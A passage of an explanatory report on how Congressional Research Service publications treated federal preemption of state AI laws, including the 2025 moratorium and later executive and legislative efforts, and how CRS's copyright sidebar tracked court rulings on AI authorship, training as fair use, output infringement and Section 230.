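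On May 22, 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as Section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. R48555, dated June 4, includes the argument for overriding state laws, but neither its text nor its 170 footnotes mention the moratorium, which the Senate had yet to debate. Timing doesn't fully explain the omission, because two of the footnotes cite a web page updated on May 28.

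CRS's general guide to the law, *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), explained when federal law displaces state law and summarized both sides of the policy debate. Supporters of preemption value uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want states to experiment, think state governments answer more directly to voters, and rely on state courts to compensate people whom federal rules fail to protect.

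That guide is not about AI. Neither the Congressional Research Service's February 2025 selection of AI products nor its November 2026 selection has a title on preemption of state AI laws.

### How the moratorium would have worked

The Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or courts can infer preemption from a statute's structure and purpose. Under the moratorium, no state or local government could enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The definitions in the table come from Adkins and colleagues.

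| Type of preemption | When it applies | The moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Express | A federal law says that it displaces state law | Yes: this was its whole method |
| Field | Federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add rules | Unlikely: Congress had no broad system of AI regulation |
| Conflict (impossibility) | Nobody can comply with both federal and state law | Unlikely: the moratorium gave developers no federal duties for a state law to contradict |
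| Conflict (obstacle) | State law gets in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve | Possible for state laws that its wording did not clearly cover |

Under the proposed moratorium, states could have kept their AI laws and passed new ones, but could not have enforced them for ten years. There were exceptions, which lawyers call savings clauses. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* gives the example of state laws whose main purpose and effect is to remove legal barriers to AI.

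General laws that also affect AI were the hard cases. For instance, a state ban on hiring discrimination applies to an employer who uses software to choose candidates. The R Street Institute thought courts might read unclear wording narrowly, so that the moratorium covered only laws about AI itself. It based this on the presumption against preemption, under which courts assume that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers unless it clearly said so.

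But the presumption may not have helped, because in 2016 the Supreme Court suggested that it does not apply to express preemption. Adkins and colleagues reported that several federal appeals courts had since agreed, while one still applied it in areas that states have historically regulated. The guide also warns Congress that courts can still find implied preemption when a law has an express clause. A judge could therefore have read the moratorium more broadly than its supporters said they intended.

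A more basic objection was that the moratorium removed state rules without replacing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that preempting all state AI rules was probably unnecessary for now. It preferred to start with federal rules on national security risks, and perhaps on transparency, and revisit the division of powers as Congress learned more. Other industries have national rules that justify overriding state laws, but R48555's account of federal law shows that Congress had written few rules for AI.

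### After the Senate vote

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Negotiators had by then cut the moratorium to five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group with a side in the debate, estimated that it would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars. That estimate is a better measure of the patchwork than R48555's count of 1,000 bills.

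Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection of federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, blames its failure on bad drafting and on the Senate's rules for budget bills. The second explanation fits what followed better, because the effort returned that autumn despite the nearly unanimous vote. Congress left preemption out of a defense bill in December.

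Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed agencies to challenge those laws in court, issue guidance on how existing federal law applies, and attach conditions to federal funding. The Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order singled out Colorado's 2024 law. The order does not itself override any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts explained in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

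The order therefore depends on older statutes, and the case for reading preemption into them looks weak. In *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for Vermont legislators, Sehgal (2026) pointed out that Congress never gave the Federal Communications Commission clear authority over AI development. The FTC can prohibit unfair and deceptive practices, but Sehgal thought that this would override a state AI law only if the law required a company to act unfairly or deceptively. Few state laws are likely to create this kind of conflict, known as impossibility. The Justice Department can also argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It set up a task force for such lawsuits on January 9, 2026, and was the only agency to meet the order's March 11 deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

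On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state AI laws. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports that Democrats responded with a bill to repeal the December order. Representative Don Beyer, a supporter of the bill, objected that the administration wanted to "kill state AI laws" without even minimal federal protections.

Later drafts in Congress paired limits on state laws with federal requirements for AI companies. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year ban on state regulation of AI model development. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group told Roll Call that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced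 AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September went further, combining preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Congress has passed neither. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to persist despite the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, but thinks the new Congress could agree on a federal standard.

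### Does neutrality get in the way?

One objection to CRS's neutrality is that it gives members a list of options without telling them which are good. Parts of R48555 support this. Harris repeated the claim that state laws burden small companies but did not estimate the cost. Federal regulators had already used sandboxes in consumer finance, but the report does not discuss whether they worked. It also presents an objection to Altman's licensing plan without assessing the plan or the objection.

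In CRS's defense, members of Congress disagree about aims as well as facts. Elected officials should decide how much innovation to risk for more safety, and CRS would lose the trust of one party or the other if it kept making that judgment for them. Harris also drew conclusions when the evidence was clear, such as that agencies had not fully met their own AI obligations. Of the 35 recommendations that GAO made in 2023, 31 were still open in May 2025.

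This defense doesn't apply to questions of fact. CRS could assess what audits have achieved elsewhere, or what it costs a small company to comply with Colorado's law, without telling anyone how to vote. Its attorneys made this kind of judgment in 2026 when they questioned the legal basis for the tariff on chips bound for China.

Neutrality also doesn't explain the report's gaps on state laws. R48555 gives critics' arguments against these laws but omits the arguments for letting states experiment, which Adkins and colleagues had summarized two years earlier. The moratorium provision had already passed one chamber, and CRS could have described its wording and the arguments on each side without recommending a vote.

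## How did its answers on AI and copyright change as courts ruled?

Congress has not changed copyright law to deal with AI, so judges have had to apply existing law. Christopher Zirpoli, an attorney at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), began following their decisions in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a Legal Sidebar (LSB10922). CRS published the first version on February 24, 2023, three months before the first of its AI primers. The sidebar had reached version 10 by July 2025, and CRS updated it again on November 17, 2026.

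All these versions address three questions: whether anyone can hold copyright in AI output, whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works without permission, and whether AI output can infringe the copyright in existing works.

### Who counts as an author?

American copyright law protects "original works of authorship", but neither the Constitution nor the Copyright Act defines an author. The U.S. Copyright Office registers only works created by human beings. Courts had taken a similar view in a few cases, including one about a living garden and one about a book supposedly inspired by celestial beings. Zirpoli first wrote for the Congressional Research Service that courts had also refused copyright protection to a monkey who took photographs. In May 2023, the Service made this more precise, saying the court had held that the monkey could not sue under the Copyright Act.

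In June 2022 Stephen Thaler challenged the human-authorship rule by suing the Copyright Office for refusing to register a picture that, he said, an AI program called the Creativity Machine had made on its own. The February and May 2023 versions described the case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, as still pending. In August 2023 a district court ruled against Thaler, reasoning that only humans need copyright as an incentive to create.

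The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025, but it relied on the wording of the Copyright Act. The act makes copyright last for 70 years after the author's death, lets a widow or children inherit certain rights, and requires a signature to transfer ownership, none of which fits a machine. The Copyright Office already required human authors before Congress passed the current act, so the court inferred that Congress meant to keep the rule. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026.

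That refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves the appeals court's decision in place. The judges relied on the statute and did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, so it is unclear whether Congress could give copyright to works made entirely by machines.

Thaler's case was unusual because he claimed no creative role. Kris Kashtanova, by contrast, had illustrated a graphic novel with images from the AI program Midjourney and described many rounds of prompting, selecting and editing. On February 21, 2023, three days before Zirpoli's first version, the Copyright Office decided that the images had no human author. It compared a person who uses such a program to "a client who hires an artist". It also recognized copyright in the novel's text and in the arrangement of words and pictures. The February, May and September 2023 versions don't mention that these parts were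 protected, so a reader could have thought the whole book was unprotected.

The Copyright Office's position became firmer. In its March 2023 guidance, the office said that protection depended on how much creative control a person had, and told applicants to disclaim the parts that AI made. In January 2025 the office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give people enough control to make them authors, because a prompt is only an idea and copyright doesn't protect ideas. In the first version, Zirpoli had reported a law professor's similar argument that someone who asks for a painting of hedgehogs at a tea party contributes only an idea. People can still protect what they add themselves, and the office has registered hundreds of works that include AI material on that basis.

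Critics of the Copyright Office's position compare AI programs to cameras. The Supreme Court held in 1884 that copyright can protect a photograph if the photographer chose elements such as the composition and lighting. The Copyright Office replies that people who write prompts have much less control over the result. One of Kashtanova's lawyers objected that some photographs and modern art also depend on chance, and that the law has never required such exact control.

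Courts have not yet settled this question. In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the creator of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image made with Midjourney and then edited, is suing the Copyright Office for refusing to register it. Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial, and the case was still pending in November 2026. The court does not have to follow the office's reading of the law.

The 2023 versions also discuss who would own any copyright in AI output. Zirpoli thought a user might be like a photographer and an AI company like a camera maker, although the company's creative choices might give it a stronger claim than a camera maker has. He also noted that OpenAI's terms assigned any rights to the user. The July 2025 version omits this discussion, which made sense because the question matters only if the output has an author.

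### Is it legal to train AI on copyrighted works?

Training usually involves copying, and copying a protected work without permission is normally infringement. AI companies argue that training is fair use, which the Copyright Act allows. Courts weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part is;
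4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose, as a parody does. The Supreme Court has called the fourth factor the most important.

In February 2023, Zirpoli could only report each side's arguments. OpenAI said training creates a useful new system and that the public never sees the copies. It relied on an earlier ruling that let Google copy entire books for a searchable database. Getty Images, which accused Stability AI of copying at least 12 million of its pictures, appeared to argue that the resulting product was commercial and undermined the market for the originals.

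The May version added the example of "Heart on My Sleeve", an AI-generated song that sounded like Drake and The Weeknd and was heard millions of times. Zirpoli used it to illustrate the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. This kind of competition became the main dispute two years later.

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California issued the first rulings on generative AI. William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, about the books used to train Claude, and Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, about those used to train Llama. Both ruled that the training itself was fair use. The table combines the Congressional Research Service's July 2025 account with *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of Chhabria's ruling.

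| Issue | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | Favors fair use: "quintessentially transformative" | Favors fair use: "highly transformative", which outweighed Meta's commercial aims |
| 2. Nature of the books | Against: Anthropic used them for their expressive qualities | Against, but with little weight |
| 3. Amount copied | Favors fair use: training reasonably required entire books | Favors fair use: models work better with more good text |
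| 4. Market effect | Favors fair use: Claude does not produce infringing text that would replace the books | Favors fair use: the authors had no evidence that Llama would hurt their sales |
| Pirated copies | Keeping them in a "central library" was not fair use | Downloading them was fair use because Meta's purpose was training |

The judges disagreed most about market dilution, the harm to authors when AI floods the market with competing works that don't copy theirs. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competing works but which copyright law does not try to stop. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy" because one person with an AI model can produce countless works with very little effort. He expected Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson to keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies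 of Johnson to lose some of theirs.

Meta won because the thirteen authors barely raised this argument. They argued instead that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of license fees. Chhabria found the snippets too small to matter and held that authors have no right to the market for licensing books as training data.

CRS's summary is milder than the ruling. It reported that the fourth factor might weigh decisively against fair use in other cases, but Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal "in most cases". That remark isn't binding, but it is useful to Congress in deciding whether to wait for the courts. CRS also left out Chhabria's conclusion about license fees, even though the July 2025 and November 2026 versions both discuss licensing at length.

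The other disagreement was over piracy. Alsup allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought, but not to build a library from pirate sites. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a site that follows AI copyright cases, quotes his view that such piracy is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if a company uses the copies for training and deletes them at once. He did not need to base his decision on that view, because Anthropic had kept pirated books after deciding not to train on them. Chhabria did not analyze Meta's downloads separately, because Meta had made them to train Llama. Anthropic asked for an appeal or reconsideration, arguing that the two decisions "cannot be reconciled" on this point.

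In July 2026 the court approved a settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to copyright owners and their attorneys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026). The class was people whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, so Anthropic had to pay for how it got the books even though it had won on training. The case settled before an appeals court could resolve the conflict with *Kadrey*.

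By November 2026, one survey had counted over 150 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States. That September, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI and urged the court to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted texts is illegal. The Copyright Office, which like CRS is part of the Library of Congress, had taken a different position in May 2025, concluding that some training would be fair use and some would not. It also thought market dilution could count against AI companies.

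### The ROSS ruling

The first appeals court decision on fair use in AI training came in a 2020 lawsuit by Thomson Reuters against ROSS Intelligence, a legal research startup, for copying headnotes from its Westlaw service. Headnotes are short statements of the points of law in a court opinion. A contractor for ROSS used thousands of them to write the questions in about 25,000 training memos. ROSS trained its program on these memos to find passages in court opinions that answer a lawyer's question.

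The Congressional Research Service covered Thomson Reuters v. ROSS in September 2023, after a district judge left the facts about fair use to a jury. Zirpoli noted that ROSS's program might not count as generative AI, but that similar facts might matter for generative models. In February 2025 the same judge ruled against ROSS without a jury. The July 2025 version described two victories for AI companies on training but didn't mention this case, which an AI company lost.

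The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete with Westlaw directly. Its advertisements compared the two products, and some law firms switched. The court's reasoning was at first sealed, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

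In November 2026, CRS wrote that the decision may have limited importance for generative AI, because ROSS's program created no new expression. That difference matters, since Chhabria found Meta's use transformative partly because Llama can generate many kinds of text. But according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

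ROSS lost even though its program showed users only court opinions, which have no copyright. Authors could cite the ruling to argue that a company can harm the market for their work even if its product never reproduces any of it.

### When does AI output infringe?

To show that an AI output infringes, a copyright owner must prove that the program copied the work and that the output is "substantially similar" to it. Courts sometimes accept access to a work as indirect evidence of copying, and proof that a company trained its program on the work might show access. The versions up to July 2025 list access as the first requirement. The November 2026 version states the test better, with copying as the requirement and access as one way to prove it.

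Substantial similarity is harder to define. Some courts ask whether two works share a "total concept and feel", and others ask whether an ordinary person would fail to tell them apart. Courts also consider how much of the older work the new one takes and how important that part is.

Copyright does not protect style alone, because it covers particular works. A song in Drake's style that copies none of his lyrics or melodies probably does not infringe copyright. Imitating his voice might violate state laws on the right of publicity, which CRS covers in a separate sidebar (LSB11052). Copying fictional characters is riskier, because characters can have their own copyright. Disney and Universal are suing Midjourney over images of characters from *Star Wars*, *Frozen*, *Minions* and other works.

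The November 2026 version leaves out some useful material on outputs. Earlier versions quoted OpenAI's view that infringing output is "an unlikely accidental outcome" and cited a study that found significant copying in less than 2% of Stable Diffusion images. From September 2023, they added that the researchers thought that figure was probably an underestimate.

Those versions also explained that a user could be liable for the prompt, and that the AI company could be liable if it was able to supervise the infringement and profited from it. Users may not know that the work they are copying exists. No ruling that CRS reports has settled who is liable, so it is unclear why CRS cut this explanation.

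### What Congress could do

In 2023 Zirpoli suggested that Congress could clarify whether copyright protects AI-generated works, who their author is, or when training is fair use. It could also wait, because the courts and the Copyright Office had had little time to address these questions.

By November 2026 the choice of author was no longer on the list, and CRS could point to specific proposals in the 119th Congress:

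- The COPIED Media Act, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act and a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would make companies liable for training on some or all copyrighted material.
- The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a company had trained on their works.
- The CLEAR Act would require companies to tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they used.

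CRS also added a discussion of how companies could pay for training data. Options include compulsory licenses, a way for copyright owners to opt out, and collective organizations like those that manage music rights. The Copyright Office has reservations about compulsory licenses and opt-outs, and wants the government to let voluntary licensing develop for now.

Meta's experience, which CRS doesn't mention, shows the difficulty of licensing books. According to Chhabria's order, the company discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, then found that individual authors usually held the rights and that no organization licensed them collectively. Chhabria still thought that AI companies would find a way to pay if they had to.

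Congress can still wait for the courts, an approach the White House endorsed in its March 2026 framework. Waiting worked well for Thaler's question, which Congress never had to address, but less well for training. Fair use depends on the facts of each case, and companies can settle before an appeals court rules, as Anthropic did. A few more years of lawsuits may bring more decisions but still no clear rule.

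### Which early statements held up?

Zirpoli's accounts of the human-authorship rule, the four fair use factors and the lack of protection for style remain accurate. In February 2023 he thought it "difficult to predict" whether the law would protect AI output. Courts have since answered this for works with no human author, but not for works people make by writing prompts. The early statement that the fair use arguments "may soon be tested in court" was right, though the first rulings on generative AI took more than two years. Courts have not yet settled the question of market dilution.

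The biggest gap in the 2023 versions is pirated books as a source of training data. Zirpoli wrote about material from public websites but did not mention piracy, even in September, when he listed authors' lawsuits against Meta. Piracy later led to the $1.5 billion settlement.

### Section 230 and chatbots

A related question is who is liable when a chatbot defames someone. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from being sued as the publisher of someone else's information. It does not cover intellectual property, so it is no defense to the copyright suits. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (LSB11097, 2023), by Peter Benson and Valerie Brannon, examines whether a chatbot's output counts as someone else's information. Many courts deny protection to a service that "materially contributed" to what made the content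 unlawful.

A chatbot writes its own text and can invent claims that nobody has made before, which suggests that the company is responsible for them. But it also works from users' prompts and other people's data, and courts have protected search engines when their snippets or suggested search terms were allegedly defamatory. Benson and Brannon expected the answer to depend on the product and the claim, with a tool that retrieves text more likely to be protected than one that composes it. Congress could wait for the courts or amend Section 230, for example through a Senate bill to exclude generative AI, though the First Amendment might limit any new liability.

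Courts have had little chance to decide whether Section 230 protects AI-generated content. An expert told Fortune (2025) that the law "almost certainly" does not, and that the chatbot company Character.AI had not used it as a defense in a lawsuit against the company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that many of the first chatbot cases rely on legal theories that don't involve Section 230.
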